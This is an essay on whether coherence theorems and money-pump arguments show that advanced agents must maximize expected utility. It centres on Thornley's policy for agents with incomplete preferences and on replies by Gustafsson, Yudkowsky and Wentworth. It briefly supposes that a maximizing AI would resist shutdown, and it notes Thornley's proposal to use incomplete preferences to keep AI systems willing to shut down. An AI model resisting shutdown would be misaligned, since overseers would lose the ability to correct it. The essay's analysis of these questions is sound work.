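The theorem is simplest when there are finitely many states and the agent can mix a finite set of basic strategies. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) builds on this version. If the set of available points has a curved edge, an undominated point may not be best under any positive probabilities. For example, if the points fill a disc of radius 1 around (0,0), then (1,0) is undominated, but it is best only for an agent that gives the second state a probability of zero. The paper handles such cases with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) requires, among other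 things, that payoffs vary continuously from state to state. In *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), some undominated strategies are only limits of strategies that maximize expected utility. These complications matter to statisticians, but they are not the coherence argument's biggest problem.

### Where the proof needs complete preferences

The first step gives each strategy one number per state, which isn't always possible. Suppose that the bet on red pays out the Fabergé egg and the bet on black pays out the wedding album. If an agent has a preferential gap between the two, no numbers in the table can represent its preferences, for the same reason that no utility function fits them. Without numbers, the strategies can't be plotted as points on the graph, so the geometric argument can't begin. As Thornley objects, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences within each state are complete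 and transitive, so it can't show that an agent must have such preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

Demski gets the numbers by ranking the options within each state and applying the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to that ranking. He calls this "a little unsatisfying" because it means assuming the theorem's axioms. He then sketches how he could drop two of them. Treating each coin toss as part of the state of the world would let him drop independence, and a theorem by Marcus Pivato would let him drop continuity, though some utilities would then be infinite. His defense dates from 2018, nearly five years before Thornley's post, and it offers no similar way to drop completeness or transitivity.

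Calling the coin toss better in both states requires a second assumption, that the agent already values coin tosses by their expected utility. An agent that tosses the coin never receives 2. If the ball is red, it gets either 4 or 0, and someone who prefers a certain 1 to that gamble might not agree that they lose anything by declining. The theorem extends expected utility from gambles with known probabilities to states with unknown ones. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't apply to an agent that doesn't already maximize expected utility when the probabilities are known.

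We can partly repair the proof by giving an agent with gaps several numbers per state. Demski points out that the geometry doesn't require the columns of the table to be states. If they are people, the same proof shows that any undominated group decision maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities, which is close to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The columns could also be the standards by which a single agent compares eggs and albums. The separating line would then give each standard a weight, and every undominated plan would be the best under some set of weights.

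This is probably the most that a defender can get from the complete class theorem. But the theorem is about plans, and the agent may have no preference between two undominated plans that call for different weights. Some of Thornley's critics replied that only outward behaviour counts, so an agent that follows such a plan is a maximizer whatever its preferences are. That is a claim about what the theorems are for, which needs its own argument.

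### Omohundro's derivation

Unlike Wald, Savage and the others, Omohundro claimed to prove what the coherence argument needs. In his 2007 paper, he promised the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". In a talk on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), he argued that self-improvement would turn neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers into the same kind of rational economic agent, "no matter what you start with".

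Thornley finds two errors in the derivation. The first is that Omohundro ignores completeness. Omohundro shows that an agent with circular preferences can be exploited, and correctly infers that an agent that can't be exploited has no circles in its preferences. But he then treats "no circles" as if it meant "transitive", and treats any transitive set of preferences as a total order, in which every option has a definite place in the ranking. A total order easily gives you a utility function, since you can number the options from worst to best.

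Both inferences fail if the agent can have gaps. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but has a gap between onion and mushroom. These preferences don't form a circle, but they aren't transitive. The owner of the egg and the album is a counterexample to the second inference. If the owner prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg and has no other preferences, the owner's preferences are transitive but leave the album unranked.

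The mistake is easy to make if you picture an agent that strictly ranks every pair of options. A pizza eater like that has to rank onion against mushroom. Putting mushroom first would create a circle, so onion must come first, and the preferences are transitive. The reasoning is valid for that agent, but it assumes completeness.

According to Thornley, Omohundro's second error is to ignore continuity. Thornley found the section on gambles with known probabilities "too quick to make much sense of". Omohundro describes it as a simpler variant of an argument the economist Jerry Green made in 1987. But Green assumes all of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms except independence, and claims to offer "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence. Since Green's argument assumes completeness and continuity, it can't be the source of a proof that agents must satisfy them.

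The gap over continuity allows a counterexample even when preferences are complete. A hospital administrator stricter than Yudkowsky's Robert might always choose the option that saves the most lives on average and look at the cost only to break ties. To this administrator, even a tiny chance of saving a life is worth more than any amount of money. That preference violates continuity, and no ordinary utility function can represent it. Yet the administrator never picks an option that is worse in one respect and better in none. Strictly speaking, this refutes the first premise of the coherence argument.

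This exception does little to ease worries about AI. The administrator is still a maximizer in every sense relevant to those worries, and one of Thornley's commenters noted that mathematicians can already represent such preferences with a list of utilities compared in order. An AI that put winning at chess above everything else in this way would resist shutdown as strongly as Omohundro's robot. Incomplete preferences are a more interesting exception because they might make an agent behave differently.

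### Money pumps and theorems

Even if no theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility must lose, a collection of money pumps, one for each axiom, might. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022. Thornley replies that the conclusion of a money-pump argument isn't a theorem. You can prove the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem without assuming anything about what agents are like. But to predict what an AI will do from a money pump, you have to assume something about how it will choose at each step, and that assumption may be false.

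He also points out that philosophers usually use money pumps to argue that rationality requires agents to satisfy an axiom, while AI safety researchers use them to argue that sufficiently advanced agents *will* satisfy it. An argument can establish the first claim without establishing the second. For example, it might be irrational in some philosophically important sense to take account of offers you have already turned down, but engineers could still build a machine that does it.

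The contrast between money-pump arguments and theorems is a little too neat. Anyone can turn a money-pump argument into a theorem by writing its assumptions into the statement: *if* an agent chooses in a certain way and its preferences violate the axiom, then some sequence of offers leaves it worse off. That would be as rigorous as anything von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, but we still wouldn't know whether real agents choose in that way. The useful part of Thornley's point is that someone who says "it's a theorem" still has to defend the assumptions, even though it sounds as though they have nothing left to defend.

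### The quarrel over the name

Many of the first replies to Thornley's post were about its title. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" because the theorems exist and are clearly relevant to whether agents are coherent. He compared the post to an imaginary one called "there are no voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In Habryka's comparison, the imaginary post's writer could point out that not every voting system satisfies Arrow's assumptions, and then accuse everyone who had ever mentioned voting impossibility theorems of making an error. Habryka thought people who work on voting would be justifiably annoyed.

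Another commenter thought the imaginary post might have a point. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. If someone had been warning that all important elections are bound to be defective because of Arrow's theorem, it would be reasonable to ask whether its assumptions hold. Habryka answered that he had chosen the example because he, too, thinks the voting theorems have holes. He didn't mind a post about the holes, but he objected to defining a term so that everyone who had used it turned out to be wrong.

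One critic preferred a looser definition than Thornley's, taken from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where a coherence theorem is any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour can be described as consistent in some way. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page that predates the dispute, gives a similar definition, in which an agent must be consistent in some way or suffer some penalty. Its examples include the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and Cox's theorem. Neither includes a penalty, unless violating an axiom counts as one, so people were using the term more loosely than even this definition allows.

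Thornley told his critics to fill in X and Y however they liked. If X is pursuing dominated strategies and Y is being representable as an expected utility maximizer, the coherence argument has the premise it needs, but no theorem supports it. If X is instead violating the four axioms, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem qualifies, but the argument must also assume that advanced agents satisfy those axioms, which is what it was supposed to show. If X is accepting bets that guarantee a loss and Y is having beliefs that obey the laws of probability, there is such a theorem, but it doesn't constrain the agent's preferences. Thornley was willing to let people use the name "coherence theorem" for whatever they wanted, as long as they stopped using it to support the first premise.

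This seems to me a complete answer to the complaint about words.

Habryka was confident that almost nobody on Thornley's list held the view Thornley was attacking, that *every* sufficiently advanced AI must be representable as an expected utility maximizer. He argued that one can easily imagine an extremely powerful AI that fits the theory perfectly except in one trivial matter that never comes up. Such an AI would technically have no utility function, but he thought nobody should care. Habryka also pointed to Grace, who had said that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will make worse choices "at least in some situations, though they may not arise".

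Thornley apologized for not having been clearer and said that he was attacking a weaker claim, that for any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer, there is at least one situation in which it will pursue a dominated strategy. Grace's qualification doesn't avoid his criticism, because her sentence still implies that such situations exist, whether or not they ever arise.

The quotations that Thornley collected mostly support him. Shah's "must be executing a dominated strategy" is at least as strong as the weak claim, and so is Yudkowsky's remark that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit the pattern must be visibly shooting itself in the foot. The summary in *Money-pumping: the axiomatic approach* is less clear. It states that you are vulnerable to money pumps "only to the extent" that you deviate from the axioms. Read literally, that means agents who satisfy the axioms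 are safe, which Thornley doesn't dispute. But the next line, that other decision theories are "bad for your wealth", is too strong.

Habryka was right that the title invites misreading and that few people expected AI systems to be perfectly coherent, and Thornley was right about the mathematics. The remaining disagreement is about completeness. Habryka found it "quite reasonable" to expect completeness of advanced agents, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system that lacks it, in a situation that doesn't seem very dumb. Thornley answered that he was working on it. Others asked why anyone should expect completeness, since humans don't seem to have it and complete preferences are only a small subset of the preferences an agent could have.

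Some people have looked for better theorems. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* index lists a May 2023 post by the user Valdes, *Let's look for coherence theorems*. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, from August 2024, deals only with utility over the final state of the world. The restriction is essential, because if an agent can also value what happens along the way, any behaviour is optimal for some set of values, including that of Shah's twitching robot. Wentworth and Lorell reply that coherence was always about utility over some specific kind of thing, so a theorem can't rule out any behaviour until that thing is specified.

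One commenter told Thornley that he had shown only that nobody had proved the claim, not that it was false. Thornley replied that he thought it was provably false. He argued that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies without being an expected utility maximizer, as long as it never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. If he is right, no theorem can prove the claim.

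## Can incomplete preferences be exploited by a sequence of trades?

The simplest attempt to exploit a preferential gap is the single-souring money pump. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested it in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) develops it. Take the agent with a gap between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. The gap survives souring, so the agent also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It does prefer the egg to the egg minus a dollar. The agent starts with the egg and knows in advance that a trader will make two offers:

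| Node | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap the egg for the album and go on to node 2 | Keep the egg |
| 2 | Swap the album for the egg minus a dollar | Keep the album |

If the agent accepts both trades, it gets its egg back but is a dollar poorer. This strategy is dominated, because the agent could have kept both the egg and the dollar by refusing at node 1. Yet neither trade went against its preferences, because each time it had a preferential gap between the two options.

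This agent could have refused either trade without giving up anything it prefers, though, whereas the person with circular pizza preferences wants every swap. Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This one is non-forcing, so the trader can't count on a profit and may end up with an egg in place of an album.

An agent that tosses a coin at each node will still lose the dollar one time in four. If ranking the egg and the album were the only way to avoid this, defenders of the coherence argument would have a good reply to Thornley.

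### Thornley's policy

Thornley's policy avoids the loss without requiring the agent to rank the egg against the album. The agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down, so after trading the egg for the album, it won't trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. Keeping the album leaves it no worse off by its own standards.

Of course, any agent can escape a money pump by refusing the trade that would complete it. One of Thornley's commenters pointed out that this works even with circular preferences. But the pizza eater would have to refuse a slice they want. Thornley argued that an agent with gaps never has to act against a preference in this way, given three assumptions:

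- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance what trades it will face.
- The agent can use backward induction, which means predicting what it would choose later and taking that into account now.

The assumptions about knowledge and reasoning keep the test fair. If an agent loses a dollar because it didn't foresee a trade, its lack of information can explain the loss, which need not show a flaw in its preferences.

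Here is the proof. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C.

1. The agent moves on only if at least one of B and C is not strictly worse than A. Otherwise it would foresee the bad outcome and take A.
2. Suppose the policy then made it act against a preference. The policy would have to rule out one option, say B, for being strictly worse than A, and leave the agent with C, which is strictly worse than B.
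3. By transitivity, C is strictly worse than A.
4. So B and C are both strictly worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

Thornley says the proof generalizes easily to larger trees. It does, but the agent has to look further ahead. Suppose the agent can keep the egg or give it up. If it gives up the egg, it can take the album or refuse it. If it refuses the album too, it must choose between the egg minus a dollar and the album minus a dollar. Each refusal looks harmless on its own, because the album is no worse than the egg, and the egg minus a dollar is no worse than the album. But after both refusals, the policy forbids both remaining options.

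It can avoid this trap by looking over all the available outcomes at the start, picking one that no other is strictly better than, and heading for it. Nothing it turns down on the way can be strictly better than its target, so the policy never rules the target out. (Sami Petersen later proved more general results, which also cover chance events.)

Thornley's first version of the policy was too strict in cases involving chance. Suppose an agent turns down $40 for a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying $100. The ticket loses, but someone offers $39 for it. The policy would make the agent refuse, because $39 is worse than the $40 it turned down. After a commenter raised a case like this, Thornley agreed that the policy should apply only if no uncertainty has resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. Under the revised policy, the agent takes the $39. It ends up with less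 than the $40 it could have had, but only because of bad luck, which gives it no reason to change its preferences.

The commenter preferred a different repair, in which the agent first discards every option that its preferences rule out and uses the policy only to choose among the rest. This has the advantage of making clear that the policy's job is to settle choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

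### Gustafsson's forcing money pump

Gustafsson doesn't rest his case on the single-souring pump. He uses it to derive a rule of caution, and then builds a forcing money pump against agents who follow the rule. The derivation relies on four principles:

- **Unexploitability.** It is irrational to pay for something you could have kept for free if you knew about all the offers in advance.
- **Rational decomposition.** If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
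- **Decision-tree separability.** Whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach.
- **Future-choice independence.** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, although it may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Suppose the agent accepts both trades in the single-souring pump. Unexploitability implies that the sequence is irrational, and rational decomposition then implies that one of the trades is irrational. It can't be the trade at node 2, because the egg is no longer available by then. Separability makes the egg irrelevant, so the agent is choosing between two options with a preferential gap between them. Accepting at node 1 must therefore be irrational. Future-choice independence implies that this trade is irrational even if the agent would have gone on to keep the album.

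So a rational agent must not pass up X for a choice between Y and a worse version of X, unless it prefers Y to X.

A cautious agent refuses the first trade and keeps its egg. But its caution exposes it to what Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. The agent again starts with the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Node | Accept | Refuse |
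|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | Go on to node 2 |
| 2 | Egg minus $2 | Go on to node 3 |
| 3 | Album | Go on to node 4 |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | Keep the egg |

We can solve this from the bottom up:

- At node 4, the agent has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1, so it might choose either.
- At node 3, refusing means passing up the album for a choice between the egg and a soured album. Precaution forbids this, so the agent would accept the album.
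- At node 2, the choice is therefore between the egg minus $2 and the album. The agent has a gap between these too, so it might choose either.
- At node 1, refusing means passing up the egg minus $1 for a choice between the album and the egg minus $2. Precaution forbids this as well, so the agent accepts.

The agent has paid a dollar for an egg it could have kept by refusing four times. If small differences in money never give the agent a preference between options it can't rank, the trader can chain many copies of the scheme and get it to pay a large sum up front to make him go away. Gustafsson concludes that the preferences are at fault, so rationality requires completeness.

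Thornley's policy defeats this pump too. An agent that has turned down the egg minus $1 won't accept the egg minus $2, so it refuses at nodes 1 and 2. At node 3 it can take the album. If it refuses, it won't accept the album minus $1 at node 4, so it keeps the egg. Either way it pays nothing. Its choices at nodes 2 and 4 depend on offers that are no longer available, which separability rules out.

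Another philosopher, Wlodek Rabinowicz, instead attacked rational decomposition, the principle that an irrational sequence of choices must include an irrational choice. An agent might be undecided between two complete rankings, one that puts the album above the egg and another that puts even the egg minus a dollar above the album. Trading the egg for the album makes sense on the first ranking, and trading the album for the egg minus a dollar makes sense on the second. Making both trades makes sense on neither, because both rankings put the egg above the egg minus a dollar. So the sequence may be irrational even though no single choice is.

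Gustafsson replies that this agent judges each trade without looking ahead. Rabinowicz can fix that by supposing the agent wrongly expects to keep the album. Gustafsson's deeper objection is that a requirement on whole sequences can't help an agent avoid the loss if no single choice violates it.

### What rationality requires and what machines will do

Gustafsson considers a policy very close to Thornley's, under which an agent that has adopted a plan follows it unless it prefers to deviate. He calls this the Conservative Approach. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality *required* agents to follow this policy, but he can't see what would be irrational about deviating without that preference.

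By the time an agent that planned to keep the egg reaches node 4, the album is gone. At the start, the only reason to avoid ending up with the album minus a dollar was that the agent could have had the album without losing a dollar. Letting the lost album influence the choice at node 4 looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, as when someone sits through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, that does not establish the coherence argument's prediction about machines. He argues only that an agent may abandon its plan without being irrational, so the agent might still stick to it. Thornley observes that the prediction depends on a different version of separability, on which advanced agents will *in fact* ignore the parts of the tree they can no longer reach. That version is false if even one advanced agent follows his policy, and agents with gaps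 have a good reason to follow it, since it protects them without requiring them to act against their preferences.

A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, makes the same complaint more generally. It points out that Gustafsson's agents differ in foresight but all obey separability. The agent imagined in the post refuses to be money-pumped even if this means choosing a less preferred option along the way. Thornley's defence is less demanding, because an agent with gaps in its preferences in the right places never has to make such a choice.

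### Apples and bananas

One commenter found precaution unconvincing even as a requirement of rationality. Suppose you have a gap between an apple and a banana. You can take the banana now, or move on to a choice between the apple and a slightly worse banana. Precaution requires you to take the banana now, because moving on might leave you with the worse banana and can't get you anything you prefer to the original one.

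But nothing makes you choose the worse banana. You can move on and take the apple, since you don't prefer the banana to it. Even if you might slip up, it is unclear why a tiny risk of getting the worse banana should settle the matter. If the apple and the banana were tied, the risk would be a good reason to take the banana, but with a gap there is no tie to break. The commenter suspected that precaution seems plausible only because people mistakenly treat gaps as ties.

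The best reply is that Gustafsson's derivation doesn't depend on risk. It makes no assumption about how likely you are to choose the worse banana, so it holds even if you are certain to take the apple. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the principles, and Gustafsson suggests separability. If you know you follow some rule for settling such choices, you may think it would be irrational to break the rule when the time comes, which contradicts separability.

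The reply shows that the objection is incomplete, but it also makes the conclusion harder to believe. If you are certain to take the apple, moving on is just a slow way of choosing the apple over the banana, yet the principles together rule it out. Gustafsson also argues more loosely for precaution, on the grounds that moving on has a possible downside and no possible upside. He calls this argument slightly less conclusive, and the fruit example weakens it the most.

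### "I'll complete it for you"

Yudkowsky complained in the comments that Thornley didn't seem to realize that representation theorems and coherence theorems differ. Thornley had objected that the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky replied, "Cool, I'll complete it for you then," and offered a money pump for each assumption.

He argued for transitivity with the familiar cycle of penny swaps. For completeness, he said that whenever you can't compare two goods, he would swap them "in whatever direction is most useful" for completing a cycle, and he didn't expect you to object because you have no preference between them. He concluded that these arguments and the complete class theorem together give at least one coherence theorem, and that this refutes the post's title.

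Thornley first answered by repeating his objection to Omohundro, that the cycle rules out only circular preferences and not every violation of transitivity. The philosopher Philippe Mongin had made the same point about the classic money pump in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012). Thornley's second answer was that an agent following his policy *would* object to the swap that completes the cycle. Another commenter similarly said they wouldn't mind Yudkowsky swapping two things they were indifferent between, but might well mind if they couldn't compare the two.

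Yudkowsky asked how any of this avoided the theorem's conclusion about dominated strategies, and said that "we care about domination, not representability at all". Thornley replied that the theorem doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences. He added that an agent can't be an expected utility maximizer, or even appear to be one, unless it can be represented as one.

Yudkowsky compared this to pointing at a rock, which he said the theorem doesn't apply to either, because a rock has no preferences. He wanted to see a "powerful, future-steering thing" that violated the theory and wasn't dominated. Thornley answered that a rock is the wrong example, because we can represent it as indifferent between all options, and indifference is compatible with completeness. He told Yudkowsky to imagine an arbitrarily powerful agent that preferred A to A- and had preferential gaps between each of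 these and B.

Thornley was right about the rock, but his reply doesn't fully address the worry behind the comparison. A strategy is dominated only if another is better in some respect the agent cares about, so an agent can easily avoid dominated strategies by caring about almost nothing. Yudkowsky later described Thornley's examples as intermediate between agents and rocks. Answering him requires an agent with many strict preferences as well as some gaps in its preferences. Thornley's proof allows for such an agent, since it doesn't limit how many strict preferences the agent has.

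Yudkowsky still wanted an example of what the agent would do, given a couple of different inputs. In separate choices, each made as if it were the first, the agent in the egg and album example sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, whether or not a dollar comes with the egg. Yet it always takes the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone, so indifference can't explain why its choices between the egg and the album vary. In the single-souring pump, it sometimes keeps the egg and sometimes trades it for the album, but after trading it always refuses the second offer, so it never pays a dollar to get the egg back.

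Yudkowsky also argued that agents are dominated "when they forego free money", not only when somebody pumps money out of them. He is right by the definition of a dominated strategy, so an agent that is immune to money pumps may still pursue one. That doesn't settle whether agents with preferential gaps must pass up sure gains. One commenter replied that a preferential gap between an apple and a banana doesn't stop anyone from swapping the apple for a banana and $10,000.

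### Transitivity without completeness

Thornley's proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, so it matters whether agents with gaps have any reason to satisfy that axiom. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If his argument for completeness fails, these pumps don't apply to an agent with gaps. Commenters therefore tried to build their own pumps for transitivity.

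One money pump relies on indifference. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but is indifferent between onion and mushroom. Starting with mushroom, they pay a dollar to swap it for pineapple and another dollar to swap the pineapple for onion. The trader then offers them a dollar to take the mushroom back. Because they are indifferent between the two slices, they strictly prefer mushroom plus a dollar to onion. They accept, and end up with the slice they began with and a dollar less. Thornley's policy doesn't prevent this loss, because refusing the last trade would go against that strict preference. Thornley accepted that this pump rules out one kind of intransitivity.

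A person with foresight would see that buying the onion slice leads back to the mushroom slice, so they would stop at pineapple. They would have paid a dollar for a slice they prefer to the one they started with, which isn't a loss.

But Gustafsson has a version that works even on someone who plans ahead. The person starts with onion, and the trader offers, in order, onion minus a penny, pineapple, mushroom plus a penny, and plain mushroom, stopping when they accept. If they refuse everything, they keep the onion. Assume the penny is too small to reverse any strict preference but is enough to break a tie. They would then accept mushroom plus a penny if they got that far, because they strictly prefer it to both plain mushroom and onion. They would accept the pineapple before that, because they strictly prefer it to mushroom plus a penny. But they also strictly prefer onion minus a penny to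 pineapple, so they accept the first offer and pay a penny for a slice they already had.

In another version of the example, the agent has a preferential gap between onion and mushroom instead of being indifferent between them. A commenter proposed letting the agent choose between the two at the start. Because of the gap, it sometimes picks mushroom. It then pays a penny to upgrade to pineapple and another to upgrade to onion, so it has spent two pennies on a slice it could have chosen for free.

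Thornley answered that backward induction blocks this money pump. The agent foresees that choosing mushroom will lead to onion minus two pennies, so it reliably chooses onion at the start.

The commenter then changed the price so that the onion costs a penny at the start. By Thornley's reasoning, the agent still buys it, because losing one penny is better than losing two. But if the trader offered only a free choice between onion and mushroom, with no trades afterwards, the agent would sometimes pick mushroom. So the agent seems to pay a penny to avoid extra options. Thornley agreed that this was weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but pointed out that the agent still isn't pursuing a dominated strategy. The commenter thought the strategy was close enough to dominated to be a reason to keep transitivity. Someone else noted that people in negotiations often pay to limit their own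 options.

Here Thornley conceded more than he needed to. An agent that holds mushroom and looks all the way ahead knows that pineapple leads to onion minus two pennies, so it compares mushroom with that outcome. If the preferential gap between onion and mushroom remains when onion comes with a two-penny loss, the agent is free to stay with mushroom. If it follows Thornley's policy, it will stay, because it has already turned down onion at a lower price. It can therefore choose either slice at the start without losing two pennies or paying to avoid options.

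The same commenter then conjectured a weaker coherence theorem for agents whose preferences are transitive but incomplete. Such an agent would behave as if it had picked a utility function at random before the game began and then stuck to it. Thornley thought this sounded right and said it roughly matched a published theorem. The conjecture also explains what goes wrong for Rabinowicz's undecided agent, which in effect picks at random again between trades.

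### Surprises, memory and wolves

During this argument, Thornley said he had become less convinced that predictions about advanced AI systems should assume they know in advance what trades they will be offered. The assumption is fair in a test of rationality, but real agents often don't know what offers are coming. Without that knowledge, the two-penny pump seems to work, so he conceded that there may be reason to expect transitive preferences after all. He added that there were also reasons not to expect them, which the philosopher Adam Bales was then writing about.

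The doubt weakens his case against completeness less. An agent can avoid the single-souring pump without foreseeing it, as long as it remembers that it gave up the egg. Surprises can still leave it with only options that the policy forbids, and one commenter argued that an agent would do better to replace its gaps with indifference. Thornley replied that complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises either. Suppose an agent with complete preferences turns down $10 because it expects a choice between $9 and $11, but the choice turns out to be between $9 and $8. It ends up with less than the $10 it turned down.

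Another commenter pointed out that the policy depends on memory, and asked whether an agent could get better results by using that memory for something else. The agent can reduce the memory it needs by forgetting any rejected option that is strictly worse than another rejected option. By transitivity, the better one already rules out everything the worse one would. Still, an agent with many gaps in its preferences could build up a long list of options to remember.

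Complete preferences may have drawbacks too. One reader suggested that an intelligent system might accept some incompleteness because ranking every possible trade would take too much computation. Gustafsson answers part of this objection well. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair, and an agent could likewise have a compact method for ranking any two options when it needs to. This shows that an agent needn't store every ranking, but it doesn't show that the method would run without much computation, or that a good one exists for comparing eggs with wedding albums.

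The commenter who raised the problem of memory also worried about adversaries. Wolves look for good strategies for eating sheep, and a sheep can't escape a clever wolf by turning down the option of being eaten. It needs a clever strategy of its own, which may take a lot of memory or something close to perfect expected utility maximization. Thornley's policy doesn't help the sheep, since it applies only when the agent has a choice. But the sheep's trouble is that it lacks good options, and it would still lack them if it could rank every pair of outcomes.

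## Do agents with incomplete preferences pass up sure gains?

An agent can be immune to every money pump and still do badly because it turns down trades that would have left it better off. Yudkowsky made this point as part of his complaint to Thornley. John Wentworth, who had earlier argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, made the most detailed case for it.

### A committee with vetoes

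In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth described a pizza eater who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese and likes both toppings together best, but has no stable preference between pepperoni and mushroom and keeps whichever it has. Wentworth suggested thinking of this eater as a committee of two. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other cares only about getting mushrooms, and either can veto a trade.

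Although each member of the committee is an ordinary utility maximizer, the committee as a whole isn't. Still, nobody can money-pump it, because leaving it with a worse version of what it started with would require a trade that makes some member worse off, and that member would block the trade.

Wentworth argued that a big enough committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. For the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, two members with opposite favourites are enough if a dollar wouldn't change either one's mind. His main real-world example was a financial market, which accepts a trade only if no trader loses by it. The trades it accepts depend on how wealth is divided among the traders, so two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer.

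Wentworth read "no preference" as "keep whatever you already have". That goes beyond the definition of a preferential gap, which leaves an agent free to swap the egg for the album or keep the egg. Much of the later argument depended on this difference.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought clever traders would never accept such a market. He makes his case in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), which Wentworth agreed did not importantly misrepresent him. Suppose a market made up of Alice and Bob receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first because she would lose a pepper, and Bob vetoes the second because he would lose mushrooms. But if they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each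 gains one pepper overall.

Soares thought vetoes could make Alice and Bob pass up gains even if side payments were banned. Suppose the market will receive one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and the other is the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain almost half a million dollars.

Wentworth called this "something of an update", though he pointed out that no such argument would cause the pancreas and the thalamus to start making side trades. Soares agreed about the pancreas, but said his claim was about agents smart enough to notice what they were missing.

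### The pizza contract

Wentworth fully reversed his position in June 2023 in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell. He credited Soares with convincing him that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Whether such preferences would last now mattered because Thornley had proposed, in a contest entry, using them to keep AI systems willing to shut down.

The two authors cast themselves as a committee that has to share a pizza:

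| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

David and John share a pizza. From time to time, someone offers to replace it with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy more than either and John likes it less than either. John therefore vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

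A contract can fix this. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. But one concession may apply much more often than the other.

Suppose the pair starts with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 1/2, and gets a single offer, which is pepperoni with probability 3/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4. Under the vetoes, they end up with mushroom only if they start with it and the offer is anchovy, which has probability 1/8. They get pepperoni if they start with mushroom and the offer is pepperoni, which has probability 3/8. If they start with anchovy, they keep it. Here is how that compares with two possible contracts:

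| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both always waive them | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John always waives, David waives with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |

David would not agree to always waive his veto, because he would lose anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is for him to waive it at random, with probability q. John's waiver moves 1/8 of the total probability from mushroom to anchovy, and David's moves 3q/8 from anchovy to pepperoni. At q = 1/3, anchovy stays at 1/2 and the only net change is that 1/8 moves from mushroom to pepperoni.

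With these utilities, both would sign for any q between 1/6 and 2/3. But q = 1/3 works however strongly either of them feels about anchovy, because it requires only that both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

The gain is sure only in the sense that both have better odds. If they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, John ends up with a pizza he likes less than the one he had, and he would then want his veto back. So they need a binding contract. A single agent would need to change its preferences in a way it can't easily reverse.

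### From one contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell make a general claim about any system that has finitely many possible states and accepts a trade if and only if it prefers the new state. Its preferences, they claim, can be completed, perhaps at random, in a way that changes the distribution of outcomes only by moving some probability from less preferred states to more preferred ones.

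The improvement is strict if the preferences are "strongly incomplete". This means that there are three states A, B and C, where the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern. So do the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album, and in fact every preferential gap in Thornley's sense produces it. The argument has three steps:

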